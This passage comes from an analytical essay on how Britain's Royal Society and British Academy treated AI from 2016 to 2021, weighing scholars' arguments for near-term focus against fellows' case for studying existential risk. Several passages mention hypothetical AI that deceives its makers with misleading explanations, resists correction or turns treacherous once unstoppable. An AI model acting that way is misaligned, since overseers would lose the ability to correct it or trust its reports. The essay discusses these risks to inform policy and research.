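
Parliament was examining AI in the same period. The Commons Science and Technology Committee held its inquiry into robotics and AI in 2016, before either of the 2017 reports came out. The House of Lords appointed a select committee on AI on 29 June 2017, the day the academies released their report on data. By then the academies could show Parliament a published position in favour of rules for data and for particular uses of machine learning.

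### The 2018 review of AI and work

For their second joint project, the academies asked the consultancy Frontier Economics to search the literature on technology and employment. Frontier collected over 160 documents published since 2000, examined 47 of them in detail, and interviewed four specialists, including the chief economist of the Bank of England. The academies used this research and two workshops to produce *The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, which they published in September 2018, on the day of Joseph Stiglitz's You and AI lecture.

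Much of the literature responded to a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne had assessed whole occupations, but later researchers broke each occupation down into tasks, since a machine can take over part of a job without replacing the worker. A typist who no longer types letters may still answer the telephone and arrange meetings.

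Estimates of this kind were usually lower but varied widely. A 2016 study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that 10% of British jobs were automatable. The accountancy firm PwC used more detailed information on the tasks of over 200,000 workers and estimated 30%. The academies took 10–30% as the emerging consensus. The studies behind this range used different definitions and timescales, so it isn't a margin of error around a single forecast.

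The academies also pointed out a more basic weakness, that the studies relied on judgements about what machines would be able to do, often drawn from a few exercises in gathering opinions. Better data on tasks cannot correct mistakes in those judgements. The academies seem to have been unsure how much the field had progressed. Their review credits new data with making the analysis more reliable, but the British Academy's press release for it, *'The future of work is in our hands'* (2018), says there had been little progress in making the projections more accurate.

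According to the review, new technology had raised productivity, employment and wealth in the long run, but the benefits could take decades to arrive. One historian estimated that without James Watt's improved steam engine of 1769, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. Some groups also suffered more than others in the meantime, and the academies expected the same of AI. PwC put the risk of automation at 46% for British workers with GCSEs (the exams pupils take at 16) or less, compared with about 12% for graduates.

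The academies concluded that AI would bring neither the end of work nor business as usual. They drew partly on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines replace workers at some tasks while three other effects raise the demand for labour:

- Goods become cheaper, so people buy more of them and firms need more workers to make them.
- New kinds of task appear, such as training AI systems or explaining their results.
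- Firms install more machines, which lowers costs further and strengthens the first effect.

AGI comes up in a box of definitions, where the academies wrote that human-level intelligence, or "general AI", received a lot of media attention but "is still some time from being delivered", and that it was unclear when it would be possible. They gave no source for either statement. If it was unclear when general AI would be possible, the academies needed further evidence to call it distant, such as a list of problems that researchers had yet to solve.

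This brief passage matters to the review's conclusion that work would not end, which was a finding about narrow AI. Higher demand and new tasks create jobs only if people are better or cheaper than machines at some of the work. An AGI could also do the new intellectual tasks, so firms might give those to machines. People would perhaps keep physical work and jobs in which customers want to deal with a person. Steam engines and spinning machines replaced particular skills, so we can learn little from their history about a machine that could replace most skills at once.

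Workshop participants suggested teaching the ideas behind AI from about age seven, retraining displaced workers, reviewing trials of a universal basic income, and using local growth plans to spread the benefits. The academies put most emphasis on a broader curriculum after age 16. These measures would all help people who had lost jobs to AI, but did not address how to control AI systems.

### The workshop with the American Academy

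The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society and policy research centre founded in 1780, held two workshops on AI with the Royal Society in 2018. The February workshop, on working life, contributed to the review. Peter Donnelly FRS and John Mitchell of Stanford co-chaired the second, which took place at Stanford on 8 November. The participants came from universities and companies including Google, DeepMind and Amazon.

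The Royal Society's *AI, society and social good* records discussions that began with AI "today and in the near-term". Participants then considered fairness, interpretability (how far people can understand why a system behaves as it does) and democracy. The note does not represent an agreed position of the participants or of either academy.

Some of the discussion came close to the control problem. Participants thought that AI research was moving on from accuracy to the question of what outcomes systems should optimise for. Their example was online services that maximise clicks, which may give people what they want in the short term without serving the needs of society. As in Bostrom's paperclip example, the designers choose a goal that is easy to measure, and the machine achieves it at the expense of something they cared about more. Organisations had written many sets of principles for AI,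 but participants thought that ways to build these into machines needed further development.

The difference is how capable they imagined the machine to be. A company that dislikes what its recommendation system is doing can change the system's goal or switch it off. Bostrom's argument is about a system able to prevent this, which the note does not discuss.

Participants valued interpretability because it helps engineers find faults, investors assess risks, and people challenge decisions about themselves. They also warned that a system could give plausible but misleading explanations, which would lead users to trust it too much. This is a serious concern for long-term risk, because overseers who rely on a machine's own account of its reasons could fail to notice that it has the wrong goal. The note discusses false explanations as a way to fool or manipulate people, but does not consider that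 a machine might deceive its makers for its own purposes.

### The British Academy's own work and its philosophers

The British Academy did less on AI by itself. Its project page, *Data governance*, lists a podcast, *Big Data, Society and You*, and a blog post by Richardson, along with the outcomes of joint work. Its article on the employment review, *Gauging the impact of artificial intelligence on work*, presents technological change as a human and social challenge as much as a scientific one. It adds that the sheer pace at which technologies such as AI are developing might make this time different.

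Both points could have led to a discussion of long-term risk. If AI was developing unusually fast, there was a case for considering more capable systems early. Bostrom's argument depends on claims about goals, reasons and value, which philosophers study. The Academy elects philosophers, so it had expertise the Royal Society mostly lacked.

The employment review's steering group had four members: an economic historian, a mathematical biologist, a machine learning researcher and Sir Alan Wilson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, who belonged to both academies. The five reviewers of the Frontier Economics study included a historian of science, a psychologist, a neuroscientist and an AI researcher, but no philosopher. This was a reasonable choice for a review of employment, where economists were more useful, but it meant that nobody chosen for philosophical expertise was there to question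 the short passage on general AI.

Philosophy had more influence on the data report, since human flourishing is an idea in ethics that goes back to Aristotle. The academies used the idea to say what data governance was for, but did not ask what it would take for a machine to share that aim. The Stanford workshop included philosophers, among them Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University, but the discussion was again about fairness, interpretability and democracy.

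### The Royal Society from 2019 to 2021

None of the Royal Society's main publications on AI and data in these years was about AGI, and most developed themes from 2017 and 2018. The 2019 briefing on explainable AI dealt with interpretability, which the Society had named as a research priority in its 2017 report on machine learning. Progress on it would also help with long-term risk, because it could let people read a system's goals directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour. The Society was mainly interested in systems already in use, whose decisions a doctor, a customer or a court might want explained.

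Also in 2019, the Society reported on privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow people to analyse data without exposing all of it. One of these, homomorphic encryption, allows calculations on data while they remain encrypted. A hospital could use such methods to let researchers study its records without showing them the patients' details. This would help prevent the misuse of records in the first hospital example but would not help with the waiting-time system in the second.

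The principle of human flourishing also spread beyond the original report. The Society held a conference in November 2018 with ALLEA, the European federation of academies, which led to a joint discussion paper, *Flourishing in a data-enabled society*. ALLEA presents the paper as a call for coordination across disciplines and sectors in *Academies call for a sustainable European data governance approach*. The Royal Society's *Civil society, volunteer data science skills, and open datasets* (2020) then applied ideas from the 2017 report to charities and volunteer groups. The Society's other major digital report of 2020, on computing and carbon emissions, looked ahead to the United Kingdom's target of net zero emissions by 2050, so the Society was willing to plan decades ahead when it had a target.

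## The case for concentrating on near-term machine learning

Four people involved in the academies' work on AI published their own views on superintelligence or on the alarm about it. Neil Lawrence, Margaret Boden and Sabine Hauert sat on the working group for the Royal Society's 2017 report, and Venki Ramakrishnan was the Society's president at the time.

- Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, wrote a long critique of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2016.
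- Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, gave a chapter of her 2016 book on AI to the singularity, the supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and takes over. She put her view briefly in an interview the same year, Oxford University Press's *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016).
- Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, wrote a comment on hype and public debate for *Robotics* (2015), a feature in the journal *Nature* in which four researchers discussed how to reduce the risks of intelligent machines to society.
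- Ramakrishnan, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, wrote the essay *Will Computers Become Our Overlords?* (2019) for *Possible Minds*, a collection by 25 authors.

They all wrote as individuals. Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, a web page about a meeting linked to the collection, introduces Ramakrishnan as President of the Royal Society, but his essay was not a statement by the Society.

Their writing supports four arguments for concentrating on near-term machine learning: that superintelligence is not a realistic prospect, that no one could usefully prepare for it, that present harms should come first, and that alarm itself does damage. A reader can accept any one of these without accepting the others.

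### Superintelligence is incoherent or far off

Lawrence thought the idea of superintelligence was confused. Bostrom defines it as intelligence that far exceeds ours, but Lawrence complained that Bostrom never defines intelligence itself. Lawrence defined intelligence as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. He drew three objections from this definition.

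The first argument is that intelligence has limits. Engineers long ago built lathes and milling machines that made parts more precisely than any human hand could, then used them to make better tools. This was a kind of runaway improvement, but physics limits how precise a part can be. Lawrence expected intelligence to have a similar limit, because good decisions depend on predictions, and predictions become less accurate the further ahead one looks. Weather forecasters understand the atmosphere fairly well but still cannot forecast a particular day months away, and past a certain point more computing power helps very little.

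But a limit is reassuring only if it is close to the human level, and Lawrence tended to agree with Bostrom that the limit was far above it. A machine also wouldn't need perfect foresight to outwit people. A chess program can't calculate every line to the end of the game, but it wins because it calculates further ahead than its opponent.

Lawrence's next objection was that no machine may be able to beat humans at everything. He compared the ratio of computing speed to communication speed in machines and people. A computer that performs 10 billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second has a ratio of about 10. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a person can communicate 100 bits a second, the human ratio is about 10<sup>13</sup>. The figure for the brain is very uncertain, but the gap is enormous. People have far more thoughts than they can share, so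 they must guess what others are thinking. Lawrence suggested that emotional intelligence may come from this restriction, and that a machine without the same restriction might therefore never match human emotional intelligence.

Even if he was right, the control problem would remain. A machine could be worse than people at empathy but better at engineering, strategy and computer security, and those skills would probably be enough to make it hard to stop.

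Lawrence's third objection was to the single-minded machine in Bostrom's paperclip example, which has been told to make a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps making them to reduce the tiny chance that it has miscounted. Lawrence called such a machine a "savant idiot", meaning that it was brilliant at planning but stupid about when to stop. He argued that an intelligent system that was unsure what to do would often wait, because acting uses energy and may be a mistake.

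The disagreement depends on what the machine counts as a loss. Let *p* be the probability that it has not yet reached its target, *V* the value it places on reaching it, and *c* the loss from continuing, also measured by its own goal. It should continue whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. If *c* is large, Lawrence is right and the machine stops once it is fairly sure it has reached the target. If its goal gives no weight to energy or people, *c* is zero and any doubt is a reason to continue. Lawrence included saving energy in his definition of intelligence, so he assumed a loss that Bostrom's machine might not count.

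Lawrence also pointed out that even the simplest person balances many conflicting goals, so he thought a machine with one crude goal would fall short of human intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the paperclip example as a model of a real system. But a machine can have many goals without having ours. Boden described a program called MINDER, which simulates a nursemaid who has to feed several babies, watch them and keep them from falling into ditches. The program decides which job is most urgent, but it balances only the goals its programmers gave it. If the programmers cared about the babies' freedom but forgot to include it, a more capable version might keep the babies out of the ditch by never letting them move.

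Boden saw nothing magical about the mind, so she thought computers could in principle equal human intelligence and probably surpass it. But she called the singularity "nonsense", because nobody was anywhere near general intelligence. The AI of 2016 was all narrow, and most researchers had given up on building a single system that could see, speak, learn and move. She thought faster computers would not be enough, because human-level AI would require a complete theory of human psychology. She concluded that the project was too difficult and expensive, and would probably never succeed.

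Ramakrishnan had similar doubts. He wrote that the hype about AGI "smacks of science fiction", partly because scientists did not yet understand how the brain remembers a phone number. He also cited Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, who had said that designing a robot that could clear a table and wash the dishes was a huge challenge.

Both assumed that people must understand human intelligence before they can build something like it. Ramakrishnan's essay contains evidence against this. He described how the self-taught AlphaGo Zero became stronger than the version that had started from human games. A similar program, AlphaZero, took less than a day to learn chess well enough to beat the best conventional chess programs. He added that scientists had "no idea exactly how" such machine-learning programs reached their conclusions. Lawrence, too, attributed AI's recent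 successes to more data and computing power rather than new ideas. Evolution is another counterexample, since it produced the human brain without any theory of psychology.

These Go and chess programs made a complete theory of the mind look less necessary, but they did not show that general intelligence was close, because both games are narrow tasks. The physicist Frank Wilczek, another contributor to the same collection, thought the advantages of natural intelligence over artificial intelligence were substantial but temporary.

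### Nobody could yet give useful advice

Even people who think superintelligence is possible may doubt that anyone can prepare for it. Lawrence argued that giving good advice about a technology requires knowing roughly what form it will take and when it will arrive. Bostrom was concerned with changes 30 or more years away, and Lawrence's second premise was that forecasts that far ahead usually get both wrong. On this view, rules written in 2016 for superintelligence would probably have applied to something that never existed.

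One of Lawrence's examples was Jules Verne, who predicted in 1865 that Americans would reach the Moon but had them fired from an enormous gun. Another was Xerox PARC, a computing laboratory in California, where researchers in the 1970s planned for a paperless office. Offices then used more paper than ever for years. Lawrence expected AI to spread in the same untidy way. Doctors, for instance, would need to know more about data before machines could replace any of them.

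Lawrence found the same weakness in Bostrom's discussion of how superintelligence might arise. Bostrom wrote at length about whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) and dismissed direct connections between brains and computers as too difficult. Lawrence thought this was the wrong way round. Patients with spinal injuries or motor neurone disease already had a use for such connections, and anyone who understood the brain well enough to copy it would also know how to connect to it. If he was right, the first powerful systems would combine people and machines, and advice about humans competing with separate computers would not apply to them.

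Lawrence also doubted that governments could steer research by funding safe work and blocking dangerous work, because officials can't block a discovery that nobody expects. He compared AI research to the voyage of Columbus, who set out for Asia, found America and never realised what he had found. He accepted some regulation but wanted regulators to work closely with researchers and respond as the technology changed.

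These are good reasons to distrust detailed plans, but the same uncertainty applies to reassuring forecasts. If nobody can predict AI 30 years ahead, nobody can be confident that it will be safe or that superintelligence is more than 30 years away.

Some questions are also worth studying before anyone knows what the technology will look like. Verne was wrong about the gun, but travellers to the Moon would need air however they got there. Bostrom's claim that most goals give a machine a reason to resist correction is likewise meant to apply whether the machine is a copied brain or a neural network. Researchers could study how to build systems that accept correction, and test their methods on the simple systems they already had.

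The cognitive scientist Jim Davies went further in *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence* (2016), proposing a well-funded project to make sure that the first superintelligent AI was friendly and arrived before any malicious one, though he hoped only that "we might get lucky". He thought that such a machine would be difficult to control whether or not it was conscious, so he saw no reason to wait until consciousness was understood. Lawrence's criticism applies more strongly to this plan than it would to a modest research programme, because the plan treats AI as a race with a known finish.

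The case for waiting also depends on clear evidence arriving while there is still time to act on it. People learned to regulate cars and medicines from such evidence, but it would come too late with a machine that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Waiting is therefore reasonable only for someone who finds that scenario far-fetched.

### Present harms are certain and neglected

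Lawrence and Ramakrishnan both thought AI was already causing serious problems. Lawrence pointed out that machines do not have to be more intelligent than people to have a great effect on them. With enough personal data, a fairly simple system can predict what someone will do, perhaps better than that person can. He thought this was the most obvious route to future AI and criticised Bostrom for leaving it out. Because advances by this route depended on personal data, society could influence them through new rules on data.

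Ramakrishnan had a longer list of dangers:

- Bias. A system that predicts who will repay a loan may treat membership of a minority group as a risk in itself. Engineers can correct a bias they know about, but he was more worried about the ones that nobody notices.
- Concentrated power. A few companies control most of the data, can hire the best researchers and have every reason to oppose regulation. He suggested separating the ownership of data from the firms that use them, so that people could take their data to a competitor.
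- Surveillance. Governments, including nominally democratic ones, can learn more about their citizens than George Orwell imagined.
- Work. Accountants, travel agents and many lawyers could lose their jobs. In the first industrial revolution it took almost a century before most people were better off, and he doubted that voters in a modern democracy would wait that long.
- War. Military systems that act faster than the enemy could start a catastrophic war, most likely in cyberspace.

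The argument that these harms justify a near-term focus needs two more premises. The first is that experts and officials have limited time, so work on superintelligence leaves less for work on bias or jobs. Lawrence made this point when he warned that images of Armageddon could distract people from urgent problems. The second is that work on present harms does more good, which is plausible because people can study a biased loan system, change it and see whether the results improve.

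However, the value of working on a risk depends on how bad the harm would be and how much the work would reduce it, as well as on how likely the harm is. Bias is certain, but human extinction would be far worse, so even a fairly small chance of it could justify some effort. If neglect is a reason to work on a problem, it also supports work on long-term risk, because Britain already regulated the use of data but had no comparable institution for the control of advanced AI.

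Lawrence answered that people who prepare for doomsday have to decide which doomsday to prepare for. There are countless imaginable but unlikely disasters, and multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss would make nearly all of them look urgent. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether early work would reduce the risk, which is also the main issue in the argument about useful advice. If it would, an academy could have devoted most of its effort to present harms and a little to the control problem.

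Ramakrishnan's list also shows how hard it is to separate present harms from long-term ones. In 2019, a catastrophic war started by autonomous weapons was uncertain, but it did not require superintelligence. An adviser who considered only proven harms would have had to leave it out.

### Alarm damages trust and diverts talent

The last argument is that warnings could do harm. If the public hears mainly that AI may destroy humanity, people could come to distrust useful systems, and politicians could pass laws against machines that don't exist. Capable researchers might also leave practical problems for speculative ones. On this view, experts should calm public fears and talk about what AI can actually do.

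Researchers had professional reasons to find the case for near-term work persuasive. An article in Prospect magazine described how AI researchers had fought to make their field a respected science after prejudice from outsiders and early exaggerations of their own. They were wary of anything that looked like hype, so they preferred concrete problems to speculation about the distant future.

Hauert was also concerned about hype, but she did not want researchers to keep quiet. Her comment in *Robotics* was titled "Shape the debate, don't shy from it". Joining the debate is a better response than silence, because people who hear nothing from experts will get their ideas from someone else.

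A warning can do harm and still be true. If the risk is real, experts who play it down to protect their field's reputation may lose far more trust later. Accurate discussion can also reduce alarm. Brundage wrote in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, that Bostrom's ideas were often mischaracterised. An expert who explained that Bostrom was worried about badly chosen goals, rather than robots that hate people, would correct a frightening mistake without dismissing the argument.

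There was also little sign that alarm had turned the British public against AI. Few people in the Ipsos MORI survey wanted the government to act against machine learning, although Bostrom's book had been out for more than a year. This is weak evidence, since most of them did not know the term "machine learning".

Ramakrishnan saw a different threat to trust. His laboratory produced over a terabyte of data a day, and he was used to knowing what his programs did with it, because scientists had designed the algorithms. He feared that with machine learning, scientists would have to accept results they could not explain. A computer might one day prove a theorem that no human could understand. If trust suffers for this reason, the technology is the cause, rather than the people who warn about it.

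The claim about talent is the hardest to assess. Neither Lawrence nor Ramakrishnan said how many researchers had moved from present problems to long-term ones. Davies's project would certainly have hired some programmers who could have done other things. But the subject also attracted philosophers, who would probably not have worked on medical imaging otherwise. Lawrence welcomed them to the debate even though he disliked Bostrom's contribution.

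### Where the authors differ and what they concede

Boden, Lawrence and Ramakrishnan reached similar conclusions for reasons that partly conflict. Boden thought progress towards general intelligence required powerful ideas, whereas Lawrence thought recent progress had come from data and expected this to continue. If he was right, Boden's main reason for thinking human-level AI unlikely is much weaker, because companies can collect more data without a theory of the mind.

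Lawrence and Ramakrishnan also disagreed about how well people could understand computers. Lawrence used Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to show that people can still understand a machine that outperforms them. It stored a huge number of facts and retrieved them with simple techniques, much like a search engine. Ramakrishnan thought that machine learning had already made it harder to follow how a computer reached its answer.

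Boden was the most dismissive of the singularity, but she added that some dangers of AI already deserved concern. Lawrence conceded more than Boden did. He admired Bostrom for trying to think about such distant changes, and he accepted an invitation to discuss his criticisms at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. He objected to how Bostrom studied the long term but did not claim that nobody should study it.

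Ramakrishnan was the least certain. He called the hype about AGI close to science fiction, but ended his essay by saying that he did not know whether AI would enrich human lives or make people "subservient or obsolete". He was confident only that computers would never rule over bacteria, which can survive almost anywhere. He did not recommend research on the control problem, but his uncertainty is a better reason to investigate the danger than to ignore it.

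## The case fellows made for taking existential risk seriously

Martin Rees, Stephen Hawking, Huw Price and Demis Hassabis had different reasons for supporting early work on the dangers of much more capable AI. Only Hassabis built AI systems for a living.

| Person | Academy standing | Field | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Rees | FRS 1979, Royal Society president 2005–2010, honorary fellow of the British Academy 2012 | Astronomy | Society neglects unlikely disasters |
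| Stephen Hawking | FRS 1974, died March 2018 | Theoretical physics | People could lose control of AI |
| Huw Price | FBA 2012 | Philosophy | Dismissing an odd idea can cost more than examining it |
| Demis Hassabis | FRS 2018 | Computer science and neuroscience | AGI is worth building, with care |

The dates are from the Royal Society's *Professor Stephen Hawking CH CBE FRS* and *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS*, the British Academy's *Professor Huw Price FBA* and *Lord Martin Rees of Ludlow Hon FBA*, and the Faraday Institute's *Lord Martin Rees*. Hassabis joined the Royal Society's machine learning group in November 2015 as an outside expert, because he was not yet a fellow.

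### Rees on unlikely disasters

According to CSER's *Huw Price*, Rees and Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. Rees told the World Economic Forum (2014) that governments and corporations were in denial about new risks that were improbable but potentially catastrophic. He had made the same complaint in an editorial for the journal *Science*, which opens CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013). His book *On the Future* followed in 2018, and he went through the main risks again in a House of Lords address named after the book (Rees, 2019). His argument has five steps.

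1. People can now do damage on a global scale. The Earth has existed for 45 million centuries, and Rees thinks this is the first in which one species holds the planet's future in its hands. Small groups have some of this power too. An atomic bomb requires large special-purpose facilities, which governments can regulate, but someone could modify a virus with small equipment that also has innocent uses.

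2. Failures spread. Modern societies depend on electricity grids, air travel, international finance and supply chains that deliver goods just in time. A breakdown in one place can cause others around the world, as in the financial crisis of 2008. A year before Covid-19, Rees warned that a pandemic could cause serious unrest once hospitals could not cope, which he expected to happen before even 1% of people had died.

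3. People worry about the wrong things. In the editorial he wrote that people in rich countries fretted too much about plane crashes and traces of carcinogens in food. They worried too little about disasters that had never happened. Rees (2021), in *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity this century?*, blamed the same habit for the lack of preparation for Covid-19 and quoted the statistician Nate Silver's maxim that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable.

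4. A single occurrence could be devastating. People might get no second chance to learn from their mistakes.

5. It is therefore worth paying to reduce such a risk, even if the disaster will probably never happen. A family insures its house against fire for the same reason. In the Lords address Rees applied this to climate change. He thought that the case for paying now depended above all on whether policy should discriminate between people by date of birth.

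These steps are about technology in general. They apply to AI only if AI could cause a disaster on this scale, and Bostrom gave a much fuller argument for that than Rees did.

Rees was fairly tentative about AI. In an answer for Edge, he asked whether to worry that a network of computers might develop a mind of its own, and called this a science fiction scenario. In *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015), he warned that AI was taking humanity towards a post-human future, but also called scientists "rotten forecasters". In 2019 he still thought it was unclear whether robots would be "idiot savants" or superhuman. He cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected that for decades real stupidity would be a bigger worry than artificial intelligence.

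Most of what he told the Lords about AI could have come from an academy report. He discussed software faults that nobody can trace, prison sentences and credit ratings that nobody can explain, surveillance, and the loss of office jobs. His gravest warning in the address was about biology. He doubted that the human species would survive unscathed for long if people learned to design genomes "on a kitchen table".

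Rees did expect machines to surpass people eventually. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, a version of the talk for the American Philosophical Society, Rees (2019) predicted that non-biological minds might develop unimaginable powers, most likely in deep space. He thought the dominance of robots there "should worry us less". Bostrom thought the replacement of people by machines with the wrong goals would itself be the disaster, whereas Rees seems to have regarded some forms of replacement as a natural next stage of evolution.

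Rees did not want to stop technological progress either. In an email exchange with the journalist John Horgan, published as *Cosmic Thinker Worries about Ends of Science and Humanity*, he said that humanity was not doomed and that reducing environmental risks did not require slowing technology.

### An illustrative calculation

The fifth step relies on expected loss, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates by Rees or anyone else.

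Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will kill everyone this century. Rees put the world's population at 7.7 billion in 2019, so the expected loss is 7.7 million deaths. Now suppose that research could cut the risk by one hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%. That would save an expected 77,000 lives. Driverless cars that saved 500 people a year, as in the Birmingham participants' example, would take 154 years to save as many.

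| Chance of extinction this century | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by cutting the chance by one hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 770 million | 7.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7 million | 77,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 7,700 | 77 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 7.7 | Less than 1 |

Almost anyone would act to prevent a catastrophe that had a 1 in 10 chance of happening. Rees gave an example in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, where he imagined that astronomers had found an asteroid with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in 2100. He thought people would start work on it immediately instead of waiting 50 years for better technology. He was talking about climate change, and the example fits AI less well, because astronomers have well-tested methods for calculating orbits but nobody has a tested method for calculating the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

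The calculation also depends on research being effective. If people in 2015 could do nothing useful about superintelligence, as Lawrence suspected, the last column is zero in every row.

### The objection that invented probabilities can justify anything

A critic can use the same arithmetic to make Rees's argument look absurd. Lawrence's complaint about countless doomsdays applies here, because a large enough loss would justify any precaution, however unlikely the loss is. Bostrom himself described a version of this problem called Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger persuades a philosopher to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

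Invented numbers can also gain authority as people repeat them. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, used a purely hypothetical 0.1% annual chance of human extinction in its modelling. The Global Priorities Project, a group that studied such risks, later wrote that the review had "suggested" this chance, and had to publish a correction. A reader who mistook the assumption for a finding would have concluded that humanity had about a 9.5% chance of dying out within a century.

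Rees's argument can withstand this objection if it does not rely on tiny probabilities. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is large even if we count only people alive today. A defender can agree that a one in a billion risk deserves little attention and try to show that the risk from AI is much higher. Showing that requires evidence about machines, such as how fast they are improving and whether their makers can set their goals reliably.

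A government also cannot avoid judging how probable a risk is. If it spends nothing on the risk, it is acting as if the expected loss were negligible, and it needs a reason for that too. Scientific American's *The Survival of Humanity* gives two good reasons to ignore a global risk: scientific evidence that it is too remote to worry about, and an absurdly high cost of prevention. In 2015 experts disagreed about AI, so there was no such evidence, and a modest research programme would have been cheap.

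People can sometimes rank dangers without exact figures. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) compared the risk of nuclear war with the risk from asteroids. The Cold War had produced several near misses that historians could study. AI had produced nothing comparable by 2014, which made its risk harder to rank.

The reply is a stronger argument for research than for drastic action. A ban on advanced AI would sacrifice large benefits, so its supporters would need a much firmer estimate of the danger. Research would sacrifice little by comparison and may improve the estimate.

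### Hawking on loss of control

Hawking argued that people might lose control of AI altogether. In a May 2014 article for the *Independent*, he, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. The academies' proposals on data were mostly about who controls the technology. Even a perfect answer to the question of who should control AI would not help if the company or government in charge could no longer correct its own system.

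In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He expected such a machine to redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. This is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion with a comparison to evolution added. The comparison is a little misleading, because people compete with machines by building tools and institutions, which they can do in years, rather than by evolving. But this would help only if people could trust the tools, and the most useful ones would probably be other AI systems.

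Stephen Hawking thought a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. In his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), he compared people to ants in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme. The engineers have nothing against the ants, but will kill them by doing their job well.

Hawking's fame brought these claims a huge audience but was not evidence for them, since he won his scientific prizes for work on gravity, black holes and the origin of the universe. Rees was in a similar position, and said in the lecture quoted in CSER's *Martin Rees comments in the New Statesman* that he was straying far from his expertise and speaking as a "citizen scientist".

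The two physicists disagreed about settling other planets. Hawking hoped it would allow people to survive a disaster on Earth. Rees called it "a dangerous delusion" to think that space offered an escape from the Earth's problems, because nowhere else in the solar system is even as hospitable as the top of Everest. A colony would also be poor protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably reach it by rocket.

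### Price on the cost of dismissing an odd idea

Price wrote an essay for *The New York Times* about how he became interested in the subject. It appears on CSER's website as *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. He had shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who believed he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that this came from someone who had spent his career with computers.

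An anecdote like this is weak evidence of the size of the risk, and Price's main argument did not depend on Tallinn's estimate. When the founders announced CSER in 2012, Price told reporters that people tended to regard the concern as flaky. He thought it was dangerous to dismiss the risks because nobody knew how serious they were or when they might arrive, and he wanted respectable scientists to discuss them.

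Fellows argued that a sensible person would investigate a possible danger even if it was probably imaginary. If it did turn out to be imaginary, scientists would have wasted some money and might look foolish, but that is much better than ignoring a real danger and perhaps losing everything.

Price later wrote about what prevents people from doing this. In a 2015 essay for *Aeon* magazine, he discussed cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature. Most physicists rejected the idea after 1989, and he thought it had since become a "reputation trap" in which any scientist who took it seriously would lose colleagues' respect. New evidence might therefore never get a fair hearing. The same can happen to any idea that sounds like science fiction. If only people without reputations to lose will study it, the work will probably be poor, which then seems to confirm that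 the idea was silly.

However, most odd ideas are wrong, and nobody has time to examine them all, so Price's argument requires a way to choose which ones to investigate. A reasonable test is whether an idea would matter greatly if true, whether anyone has refuted it, and whether further study could settle anything. Passing this test justifies investigating an idea, but not believing it. In 2015, long-term AI risk did well on the first two criteria, while Lawrence disagreed with Bostrom about the third.

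### Hassabis on building AGI with care

Hassabis differed from the others because he was trying to build AGI. DeepMind's stated mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis therefore accepted that AGI was possible, which Boden and Ramakrishnan doubted, and thought its benefits justified trying to build it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, newspapers reported that the founders had insisted on an ethics board to oversee how Google used their work.

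This position demands a lot of a careful developer, who has to know which precautions would work when researchers had not solved the control problem. The developer also has to remain careful under competition, because a company that slows down to test its system may finish after one that does not. But a company at the front of the field can test safety methods on real systems, which philosophers and astronomers cannot do.

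AlphaGo Zero showed that even developers might have little warning of a major advance. According to a remark in the printed text of Rees's Lords address, the program achieved its goal several years earlier than its creators expected, which made DeepMind's staff more confident of rapid progress. This suggests that a plan to take precautions shortly before AGI arrives could fail because developers misjudge the date, though it does not show that AGI was close.

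Hassabis had an obvious interest in persuading people that AGI was achievable and that DeepMind could be trusted to build it. This is a reason to judge his arguments on their merits, but his concern may still have been sincere, since people don't usually sell a product by warning that it might be dangerous.

### The open letter of January 2015

All four men signed an open letter on AI research that the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with existential risk, released in January 2015. The institute had held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) appeared the same day. CSER counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories by then. Nearly 7,000 people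 had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its winter issue.

Several of the prominent names on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) belonged to one of the two academies or joined later:

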